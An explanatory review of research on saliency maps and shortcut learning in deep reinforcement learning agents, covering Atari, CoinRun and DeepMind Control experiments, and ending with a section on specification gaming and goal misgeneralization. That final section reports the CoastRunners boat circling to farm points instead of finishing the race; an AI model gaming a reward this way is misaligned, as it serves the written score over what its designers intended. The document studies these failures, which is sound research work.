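*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) uses object masking. A program finds known objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, paints over one object at a time in the background color, and records the change in the network's estimate of an action's return. The resulting map is easier to read than a map of pixels, but it can include only objects that someone has listed, so it would omit an unlisted cloud.

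An attention layer built into a network gives each position in the image a weight and passes on a weighted sum of the features, so researchers can plot the weights directly as a map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) quotes several findings from an Atari agent of this kind built by Mott and colleagues (2019). The weights usually fell on the player, enemies, power-ups and the displayed score, which Mott and colleagues consider important for estimating value. In Space Invaders, some weights formed what they call "trip-wires" on both sides of the ship, and the ship dodged when a bullet crossed one. A large weight means features from that position reach the later layers, but those layers may still ignore them. The features at one position can also include information from its surroundings, because convolutional layers mix neighboring pixels.

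### Agents with the answer painted on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut to test whether blur maps could expose it. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders to encode the move that a strong agent rated best, then trained new networks to predict the strong agent's choices. Control networks were trained the same way but with random hints. After three million frames, all the networks played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The blur maps differed clearly in all three games, and those of the networks with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels.

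This is good evidence that a blur map can reveal a strong shortcut when researchers have a control network for comparison. But the test was easy, because the hints were nearly perfect and the researchers knew where to look. The networks also learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the maps work when a reward only loosely favors a cue, as may have happened with the Sonic timer.

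Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading Breakout agent and a control agent and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 the hint reader. With maps, 18 chose the control agent and eight the hint reader. Each time, five couldn't tell. The students saw the plain videos first, so part of the improvement could come from a second viewing. With the maps, 21 students named the hint pixels as the main thing the hint reader used, but only 18 chose the control agent, so at least three apparently saw the shortcut and didn't count it against the agent.

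The same study used maps to diagnose ordinary agents trained on reward. In the racing game Enduro, a weak agent's map highlighted the distant mountains instead of a nearby car, and the researchers presumed that the agent was using the mountains to steer. In Ms. Pac-Man, partly trained agents seemed to track the emptied corridors as a proxy for their own position and to ignore the ghosts. When a successful Pong agent lined up a winning shot, its map highlighted little besides its own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfit to its opponent.

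These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by moving the mountains or changing the opponent's play. The Pong map is especially hard to interpret because the agent has a memory. Blurring the ball in one frame does not erase what the network stored from earlier frames, so the ball can look unimportant on the map even when the agent relies on it heavily.

### The score in Breakout

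An earlier paper, *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), linked the score display to a failure in Breakout. The game has two identical walls of bricks, each worth 448 points, but the best agents of the time scored about 450 out of a possible 896. The paper suggests that the second wall looks new to the network because the displayed score is different. As support, it presents gradient maps of DQN agents in several games, which highlight the score pixels. It proposes training an agent without those pixels but does not do so.

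Their own analysis of Breakout contains another possible explanation. When only a few bricks were left, the agent often got stuck in a loop, bouncing the ball along a fixed path without hitting any bricks. An agent that rarely clears the first wall will also stop near 448 points, regardless of how it responds to the score.

The maps also show the score's effect on the value estimate, not on the choice of action. If new digits lowered DQN's estimate for every action by the same amount, the agent would play exactly as before. To test the explanation, researchers could start the agent on a full wall, once with the display at 448 and once at 0. If the score pixels are the cause, the agent should play worse at 448.

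### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46 claims, the papers treated a bright area as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behavior. They tested only three of the claims further.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) ran two of the three tests. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent repeated its old moves and did not eat the pellet. Their Space Invaders agent always started shooting from the left. After they inverted the enemy formation, it also repeated its old moves, and it failed to clear the level. In the third test, Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) ran further games with a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned to surface for air. It died mostly of suffocation.

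The survey shows that hardly anyone had checked claims based on maps. It doesn't show that most of those claims are false, since all three tests supported the original claim. Some claims would also be hard to check, such as one by Zahavy and colleagues that the network "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues argue that changing pixels is the wrong way to test claims about objects. Smudging part of the screen leaves the game's state unchanged, so it can produce an image the game would never render, and the network's response to that image may reveal little about normal play. They recommend changing the game state and letting the game render the result, which they did with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They also recommend that each claim state what is salient, what the agent has learned, and what behavior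 results.

Their first test examined whether Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, as saliency maps suggest. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets trapped above it and destroys many bricks. The maps highlight this tunnel, and the highlight should move with it if the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened on the left and strengthened on the right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern. The response depended on the tunnel's position, so the agent had not learned a general idea of a tunnel.

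The second test is closer to the Sonic timer. It uses Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player's position should determine the next move. In the agent's maps, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues thought the agent might be using the score as an index to a memorized route, since the game is deterministic and the score tracks the agent's progress along the route. They changed the displayed score in four ways, ran 50 samples of each for up to 1,000 steps, and compared the results with normal play. The table gives the correlations between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency.

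| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object masking | Correlation, blur |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four changes altered the reward, usually because the agent died early, and some did much more damage than others. The saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course in every case. Even at the highest correlation, 0.274, changes in saliency account for less than 8% of the variation in reward changes. When an agent died early, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, which could create some correlation by itself.

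Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behavior, but their experiment is stronger evidence against the explanations drawn from the maps than against the maps themselves. The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing only the score hurt the agent's performance. Steady saliency is also expected, because a network that reads the score should depend on that part of the screen whatever number appears there. The maps couldn't show how the agent used the score or how much a wrong score would hurt its performance. The experiment doesn't settle how the agent used the score either, because an agent with a memorized route and an agent whose network is merely disrupted by unusual numbers could both die early.

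The third test checked whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, as the researchers had thought from watching the maps. With object masking, the correlation between distance and saliency in ordinary play ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, it stayed within 0.063 of zero. With blur maps, the correlation in ordinary play was between −0.19 and −0.32 for every enemy, which gave the impression weak support, but this correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

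### Following saliency through training

These tests examined finished agents on a small number of games. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned maps into numbers that they could track during training. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons of the layer below according to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. They label the pixels of each object, such as the ball or the score, and add up the relevance that falls on it:

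h(o) = average over images of Σ_k R_k · R_k(o).

Here k runs over the neurons of the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the output, R_k is neuron k's share, and R_k(o) is the part of neuron k's relevance that falls on object o. They call the result attention, although the networks have no attention layer. They use the same 50 images throughout training, so any change in h must come from the network.

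Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents on Breakout with each of four algorithms: PPO and A2C, which learn only from recent experience, and DQN and QR-DQN, which use a replay buffer. Early in training, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved, relevance moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle with all four algorithms. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO. The final scores did not follow this split, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points and DQN about 200.

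The researchers then recolored the bricks and measured the relative change in score, so a drop from 400 to 20 would be −0.95. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO stayed at about 0. As a control, they recolored the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

Because of the control, this is better evidence than a map alone. It doesn't make the bricks a spurious cue, though, because a player has good reason to look at them. The fault is that the networks depended on the bricks' color, which we can tell from the recoloring but not from the object totals. The control also doesn't refute Zahavy and colleagues' theory about the second wall. It changed the score's color but not the number, and DQN agents that average about 200 points rarely get far enough to see a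 second wall.

Replay buffers seem to explain part of the difference. When Beylier and colleagues enlarged DQN's buffer from 100 or 1,000 past steps to 100,000 or a million, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%, and the agents became more vulnerable to recoloring. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Beylier and colleagues suspect that the buffer keeps replaying particular brick patterns from rewarding moments. In maze experiments by Suau and colleagues, a larger buffer instead protected DQN against a false correlation. Both results could hold, because old experience can preserve a rule the agent still needs while also giving rare screens more influence.

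A custom version of Pong included a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' relevance fell mainly on the rewarding ball, but some stayed on the useless one. When an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it sometimes still went for the useless one. Across the Pong variants, relevance was strongest on the displayed scores early in training, then moved to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and last to the agent's own paddle, at about the time the agent began to improve.

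A third case looks more like memorization. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a color on a display. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on their sense of joint position than on vision. The buttons had significantly more relevance for agents trained with randomly moving buttons. Beylier and colleagues read this as a sign that the fixed-button agents had overfit to redundant input. The evidence is thin, because the moving-button agents had hardly learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the others. The researchers don't report how the fixed-button agents performed when the buttons moved, which would have been the direct test. The difference was also inconclusive when they repeated the analysis with gradient maps.

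### When two methods disagree

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with gradient maps, blur maps and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The heavy reliance of DQN and QR-DQN on bricks appeared with every method, but other results were less consistent across methods. In the custom Pong games, the three alternative methods assigned much more importance to the agent's displayed score than relevance propagation did. The researchers think that these blurrier methods may spread saliency from the paddle onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. If so, the score is not important; otherwise, relevance propagation missed a cue of the sort that worried Zahavy and colleagues. Settling the question would require changing the displayed number, which the researchers did not do in Pong.

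The alternative methods also put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of its relevance on the labeled objects. Beylier and colleagues count this in favor of relevance propagation, but it could equally count against it when the goal is to detect overfitting to scenery. A method that concentrates on the objects a person expects to matter produces cleaner maps, but if a network relies on clouds, its map should show them. The profiles in the paper's main results leave out the background.

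Saliency also depends partly on the image itself. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share of the saliency rose even in an untrained network, which couldn't have learned to rely on anything. Comparing the trained network's maps with those it produced before training, on the same images, would help separate this effect from what the agent has learned.

### Features inside a CoinRun agent

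Maps can also start from a layer inside the network. In 2020, a group of researchers trained a small convolutional network on CoinRun for about two billion steps and examined a middle layer that locates objects. Let A(x) be the activations of this layer for image x, and let F be the rest of the network, from this layer to the critic's estimate V. The attribution of each activation is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(α · A(x)) dα.

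The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual size, so it includes the effect of any threshold they cross on the way, which a plain gradient would miss. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), so they divide that difference exactly among the activations. The researchers then grouped the channels into a few features, several of which matched objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

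They tested these labels by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer received the buzzsaw feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while deaths from other causes barely changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised deaths by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Deaths by enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The labels were therefore right but incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it died from them on 32.2% of levels, so the edited agent must have had other ways to detect them.

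Correlated objects made the maps harder to read. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In the second case, the map would show the wall as lowering the estimate. The two-number example had the same problem, because training fixed only the sum of the weights.

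With 100 training levels, the features were much harder to interpret. The critic's estimate rose smoothly over each level, as if the network had memorized how much time remained, and the features behind this estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. This led to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that understandable features tend to form if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the understandable features were object detectors. But it has only a few visual patterns, and the low-level features seemed to be memorized combinations of colors.

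Two researchers rated eight features in each of two networks for each number of training levels. The table shows their average ratings and the networks' average success rates.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

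The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could partly guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The ratings are also partly circular because a feature scored lower if it gave importance to background objects, so networks that overfit to scenery would get low ratings almost by definition. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

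If it is true, networks trained on few levels are both the most likely to rely on scenery and the hardest to interpret. That makes observational overfitting harder to find with maps.

### Inferences that need an intervention

A bright spot on a blur or masking map shows that altering that spot changed this network's output on this frame. That is enough to choose which cues to test, to compare two networks on the same images (as in the hint-pixel study), or to follow one network through training.

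A dark spot on a saliency map shows less than a bright one, because the agent may still rely on what is there. Suppose an agent jumps if either the clock or the clouds indicate that a pit is near. Blurring only one of them changes nothing, because the other still triggers the jump. Both therefore look irrelevant, yet hiding both would make the agent fall. To rule out a cue, researchers have to hide it together with anything that could replace it.

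Other claims need a change to the game itself:

- **Which property matters.** A bright object could matter because of its color, position or shape. Recoloring it and moving it separately can distinguish these.
- **What the agent has learned.** If an agent has a general rule about tunnels or enemies, the rule should still work when they appear in new places.
- **How much the agent loses.** This requires the reward with and without the change, and a control change like the one to Breakout's score display.
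- **Whether the cue is a shortcut.** The cue has to change while the correct action stays the same. The displayed score in Amidar meets this condition, but a clock in a task with a real deadline does not.

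## What happens to trained agents when colors, objects or backgrounds are altered?

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent on Breakout and then added small decorations to the screen, such as a plain rectangle or diagonal lines. The ball, paddle and bricks behaved as before, and a person would have carried on playing, but the agent failed. Further training on the decorated screen took about as long as learning the game from scratch, or longer. Leaving the agent unchanged and using a second network to redraw each decorated frame in the style of the original game worked better. The agent's rule for playing Breakout was therefore still usable, and the fault must have been in how its encoder handled the new picture.

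*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested agents on variations built into Atari games. Many of these games have mode and difficulty switches that change things like the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. In four games, DQN agents trained on the default setting did badly on other settings. Dropout and a penalty on large weights both helped. But the switches can change the rules and the picture together, so you can't tell from a low score which change caused it.

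In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) put videos of real scenes behind Atari games and simulated control tasks. The videos carried no information about reward, and the agents trained with them and could have learned to ignore them, but standard algorithms still often scored much lower than without them. Scores probably fell because a small ball or ship is hard to pick out against moving clutter, so the result provides little evidence about spurious cues.

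### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A failure is more informative when the alteration targets one suspected cue. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height roughly matches the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent, and that they faltered when the opponent was hidden or stopped moving. Saliency maps had not revealed this dependence, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a careful human player might also watch.

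The fault resembles the two-number example. Suppose an agent steers its paddle toward the height

w · (ball's height) + (1 − w) · (opponent's height).

When the opponent follows the ball closely, any w between 0 and 1 earns nearly the same reward. But if w is 0.5 and the opponent stops at height 40 while the ball arrives at height 100, the agent moves to 70 and misses by 30.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, later tested six agents on a version of Pong with a "lazy" opponent, which stands still after returning the ball. The ball still flies toward the agent as before. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA here means the learning algorithm, after which the IMPALA network is named.

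| Agent | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly. IMPALA was one of the weaker agents in the normal game but lost only three points, so an agent can learn Pong without depending this heavily on how the opponent moves.

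A Pong agent has a good reason to look at the opponent. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a strong agent that makes a "kill shot" by sending the ball where the opponent is unlikely to reach it. That agent's saliency map highlights the opponent and the score display. The opponent's position is useful for aiming a shot but misleading for catching the ball, and a saliency map that highlights the opponent doesn't show which of these the agent is using it for.

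Li and colleagues also trained DQN on a version of Pong that masked the left and upper parts of the screen, including the opponent and the score, and it never learned to play well. This doesn't show that an agent needs to see the opponent, because the mask also hides the ball whenever it is on the far side.

The lazy opponent leaves some doubt about whether agents read the ball's height from the opponent, because they had rarely or never seen a resting paddle with a moving ball. The formula above suggests a sharper test. If an agent does read the ball's height from the opponent, its misses should lean toward the height where the opponent stopped and grow with the distance between that height and the ball. An agent that misses only because the picture is unfamiliar should not show this pattern.

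### Editing a game through its memory

The lazy opponent comes from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a tool for changing Atari games without access to their source code. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, so researchers can often work out what a given byte does, such as storing the height of a paddle. HackAtari overwrites chosen bytes while the game runs, which changes what appears on screen and how the game plays. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her baby, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders because the game doesn't store their positions in this memory.

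The 2025 experiments covered 17 games and 32 altered versions. Most agents had trained on 200 million frames of the unmodified games, and none of them trained on the alterations. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version, with sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25, so exact timing alone wouldn't have carried it through. Delfosse and colleagues compared scores with a measure called performance change:

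PC = ((S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)) / |S_org − R_org|.

S is the agent's score and R is the score of random play in the same version of the game. The measure is the change in S − R from the original game to the modified one, divided by S − R in the original. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play. If random play scores about −21 in both versions of Pong, the PPO agent's fall from 18 to −15 gives (6 − 39)/39, or about −0.85.

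People also played one altered version of each of 15 games. On those versions, IMPALA lost more than half of its score in nine games, including Kangaroo, Bank Heist and Seaquest, where it scored zero. The human players did not have such drops, and the paper's title is based on this contrast. Delfosse and colleagues give the number of human players as 128 in one place and 134 in another, and no corrected version had appeared by January 2026, but the difference is probably too small to affect the conclusion.

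A more serious difficulty is that each person played several episodes of each version and could learn along the way, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. Delfosse and colleagues mention such learning as a source of variation in their human scores. Comparing players who adapt with players who can't may be right for testing a claim about human-like intelligence, but it is less suitable for isolating shortcuts, because an agent with a sensible rule for the original game may also need a few attempts at a new game.

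### Changes to the picture and changes to the game

Some alterations change the game's appearance, and others change how it plays. The table below gives scores before and after each change. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the episodes.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appearance** | | | |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
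| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| River Raid: new color scheme | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| **Gameplay** | | | |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway: cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
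| Space Invaders: shields moved by one | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Kangaroo: no danger | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

The Breakout rows are the most useful for judging the effect of appearance. Repainting the bricks hardly affected PPO or DQN, although it changes a large part of the picture, while repainting the paddle and ball changes only a few pixels and reduced both agents' scores to 4. Beylier and colleagues saw DQN collapse after they recolored the bricks, so the brick result seems to vary with the color or the trained network. An agent that depends on the ball and paddle is attending to the right objects, but it recognizes them by their exact appearance.

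Training did not penalize that weakness, since the ball looked the same in every frame. As with the Procgen agents that Ko and Ok trained on a single background, the new color is unfamiliar, but the old one was never a spurious cue.

Some of the color changes may also be larger for the network than for a person. PPO received grayscale images, and the usual conversion computes brightness as 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue. Pure red (255 on the red channel) and a medium green (130 on the green channel) both come out at about 76. A person would easily see a red figure on that green floor, but the network would receive the same gray for both. The published scores don't show whether anything like this happened in Boxing, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check the gray levels.

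### Does failure on an easier game reveal a shortcut?

Delfosse and colleagues infer from the drops in performance on simplified games that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They reason that an agent that had learned the task would do at least as well on an easier version. However, a neural network may fail on any input unlike its training data, whatever rule it has learned.

The selective failures in the table partly address the objection. If novelty alone caused them, PPO should have failed on the red bricks, and its score should not have risen from 31 to 39 when Freeway's cars stopped at the edge. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one position cut DQN's score by more than two-thirds but did not lower PPO's, so DQN seems to have relied on where the shields stand. But selective failure shows only that an agent is sensitive to a particular feature, not why. DQN could have memorized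 a firing position, or its encoder could mistake a displaced shield for something else.

The Freeway results complicate the inference further. With the cars stopped, IMPALA scored 35 and PPO 8, but with the cars stopped at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. Each agent did better than before on one simplification and much worse on the other. Crossing was possible in both versions, so the agent that failed lacked a general rule for crossing roads. However, it is hard to identify a shortcut that would explain why the two agents failed on opposite versions.

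Other simplifications remove sources of points as well as danger. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers. Without enemies, only the divers are left, so a fall in score is partly due to there being fewer points to earn. Subtracting the score of random play doesn't fully correct for this, because it doesn't account for the highest score a good player could reach. Some points were still available, since MDQN scored 1,392, down from 18,170.

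Kangaroo is similar. An agent can earn points by punching monkeys on the first floor without ever climbing toward the baby. If the PPO agent learned to do this, we should expect it to score zero when the monkeys are removed. Its original score of 13,525 would then have come from a strategy that the game rewards. The agent would have ignored the task a person would infer from the story, which is a different fault from relying on irrelevant pixels.

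Whether a version is easier also depends on what the player already knows. A person knows that a parked car won't run over a chicken, but an agent trained on Freeway has never seen what happens near a stopped car, because the cars never stop during training. The agent faces the kind of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues describe for new levels.

These objections apply least to the Pong result, because the alteration targeted a cue for which researchers had a specific explanation, the way to earn points stayed the same, and five different agents failed. The drops in Kangaroo and Seaquest are larger, but they are weaker evidence for shortcuts.

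### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

An agent that receives a list or simplified map of the objects on the screen can't be misled by a color missing from its input. The 2025 experiments compared the pixel-based agent with several such agents, all trained with PPO. "Binary masks" mark where objects are on an otherwise empty image. "Planes" use a separate image layer for each kind of object. The "semantic vector" lists positions, sizes and object types from two consecutive frames.

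| Change | Pixels | Binary masks | Planes | Semantic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 |
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 525 → 513 | 527 → 108 | 357 → 25 |
| Boxing: positions switched | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 |
| Bowling: player shifted | 67 → 63 | 70 → 67 | 99 → 84 | 99 → 0 |
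| Bank Heist: two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 |

Color changes barely affected the object-based agents, and overall their scores dropped less than those of the pixel-based agent. Color matters so little to them because a program gets the objects from the game's memory, so the agents never have to learn what a ball looks like. A robot with a camera has no such program, and the result doesn't show that a network could learn an equally clean list of objects from images.

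Agents trained on object-based inputs fail in ways that depend on what those inputs include. In Amidar, replacing the usual enemies with pigs barely affected the agent that used binary masks, which don't record object type, but ruined the agents that used planes or the semantic vector, which do. The pigs probably had a different label from the usual enemies, leaving the enemy layer empty. Networks can tie their actions to familiar positions as easily as to familiar colors. When the two boxers switched positions, the binary-mask agent went from near-perfect play to losing heavily, and the semantic-vector agent could not score at all in Bowling once the player had been moved.

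The agents with masks and planes trained on 40 million frames and the pixel agent on 200 million, so the comparison isn't quite even. The Bank Heist row may also be a poor test of simplification. In the later JAXtari version of that game, the change with the same name replaces two banks with police cars. If the 2025 version did something similar, the game became more dangerous.

### JAXtari

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reimplements 45 Atari games in JAX, a programming library that can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. Researchers can change the rules and artwork in the code instead of editing memory, so they can alter things that HackAtari couldn't, such as the positions of Kangaroo's ladders. A PPO agent that learns from pixels can finish 100 million steps in under an hour. Agents found the same shortcuts in the new Kangaroo and Bank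 Heist as in the originals, so the shortcuts probably didn't depend on a quirk of the old emulator.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, with three random seeds and 10 million steps each, and tested them on altered versions without further training. The agents performed worse under most alterations. Even simplifications, and new artwork that left the rules unchanged, made pixel-based agents fail in several games. The pattern reported in 2025 therefore holds for a wider set of changes, at least for PPO.

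They also report the absolute performance change, which ignores direction, and treat its distance from zero as a sign of consistent collapse. This is weak evidence because random variation alone pushes the absolute change above zero, so the signed change is more reliable. For example, an agent that scores 90 on one altered game and 110 on another, against 100 originally, has an average change of zero but an average absolute change of 0.1.

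The training setup may have made these agents more brittle. Sticky actions were off, and during testing the agents always took their most probable action. The main source of variety was a random delay of up to 30 frames at the start, and Machado and colleagues had found that a random start alone does little to stop an agent from memorizing a run. The 2025 agents played with sticky actions and still failed, so the setup can't be the whole explanation, but the difference makes the sizes of the drops hard to compare.

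A single average over JAXtari's alterations would also combine very different kinds of change. For Enduro, a racing game, the alterations include fog, night and the removal of all opponents. One for Beam Rider hides the upper two-thirds of the screen. Others change the reward, such as one in Alien that punishes the player for killing enemies. An agent trained to shoot aliens gets no information that shooting them now loses points, so its failure there doesn't show whether it relied on shortcuts. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, and they recommend reporting results separately for visual changes, changes in dynamics, changes in reward, simplifications and harder variants.

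They suggest that researchers could also use the tool to train agents on many randomly altered versions of a game. Training an agent against opponents that sometimes stop moving, then checking whether it still tracks the ball in an ordinary game, would test the explanation of the Pong failure more directly than another altered game would.

### Video and color in simulated control

Robotics researchers usually test visual robustness on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking or swinging up a pole. Agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible score is 1,000. Two benchmarks add distractors to these tasks.

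*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) varies the camera's position and the colors of objects, and replaces the background with video. A number between 0 and 1 sets how far the camera and colors may stray from the original. The usual settings are 0.1 with four videos (easy), 0.2 with eight (medium) and 0.3 with 60 (hard). The distractors can stay fixed for an episode or change during it. Agents normally train with the distractors present, so the benchmark mainly measures whether they can learn the task despite them.

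*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. The agent trains for 500,000 steps on only the clean version of a task, then plays altered versions with its policy fixed. Two settings randomize the colors, one mildly and one strongly. Two others replace the background with video, and the harder of these also replaces the floor, which removes the shadow and other visual cues to the body's position. The score is the agent's average return on the altered versions.

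On the Distracting Control Suite, Stone and colleagues found that existing methods did badly under distraction and got worse as it grew stronger. Combining several kinds of distractor did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. On the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, agents without special defenses typically kept part of their score under new colors but lost most of it when video covered the floor. Scores on both benchmarks have since risen a great deal, mostly through defenses such as image augmentation, but agents tested on the newer KAGE-Bench still do worse after a color change.

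Neither benchmark tests for a spurious cue, because the video and the colors are chosen at random, independently of the state and the reward. A small change would turn either one into a test for shortcuts. During training, the program could choose each video frame based on how far the robot has walked, so the background would move with its progress, as Sonic's clouds do. At test time, the program could play the same video at an unrelated speed. The images would all be familiar, so a drop in score would have to come from the broken link between the video and the robot's progress.

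## How does this differ from specification gaming and goal misgeneralization?

An agent can also behave badly for reasons unrelated to timers or backgrounds. In specification gaming, it scores highly on the reward as written in a way its designer did not intend. In goal misgeneralization, the reward was correct, but in a new situation the agent competently pursues a different goal. Asking three questions is usually enough to distinguish these faults from observational overfitting.

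| Failure | Is the written reward what the designer wanted? | When does the failure appear? | What happens to the agent's competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | No | During training | It stays high, as measured by the written reward |
| Observational overfitting | Yes | After an irrelevant feature of the image changes | It usually drops, sometimes to nothing |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | After a change that separates the intended goal from another one | It stays high but serves the wrong goal |

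Observational overfitting can cause goal misgeneralization, so the two categories overlap. An agent that relies on an irrelevant color may become helpless when the color changes, or it may walk skillfully to the wrong object, which is goal misgeneralization.

### A reward for going in circles

*Faulty reward functions* (Amodei and Clark, OpenAI, 2016) describes the standard example of specification gaming. Most people would say that the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, according to OpenAI's account as reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The trained boat went in circles, hitting the same green blocks repeatedly, and scored 20% higher on average than human players.

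Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points for blocks as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps that are supposed to lead toward the goal. Shaping is safe if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for states. The terms then cancel along the way, and their discounted total over an endless run is −Φ of the starting state, whatever route the agent takes, so circling earns nothing extra. Blocks that give points again on every lap do not meet this condition.

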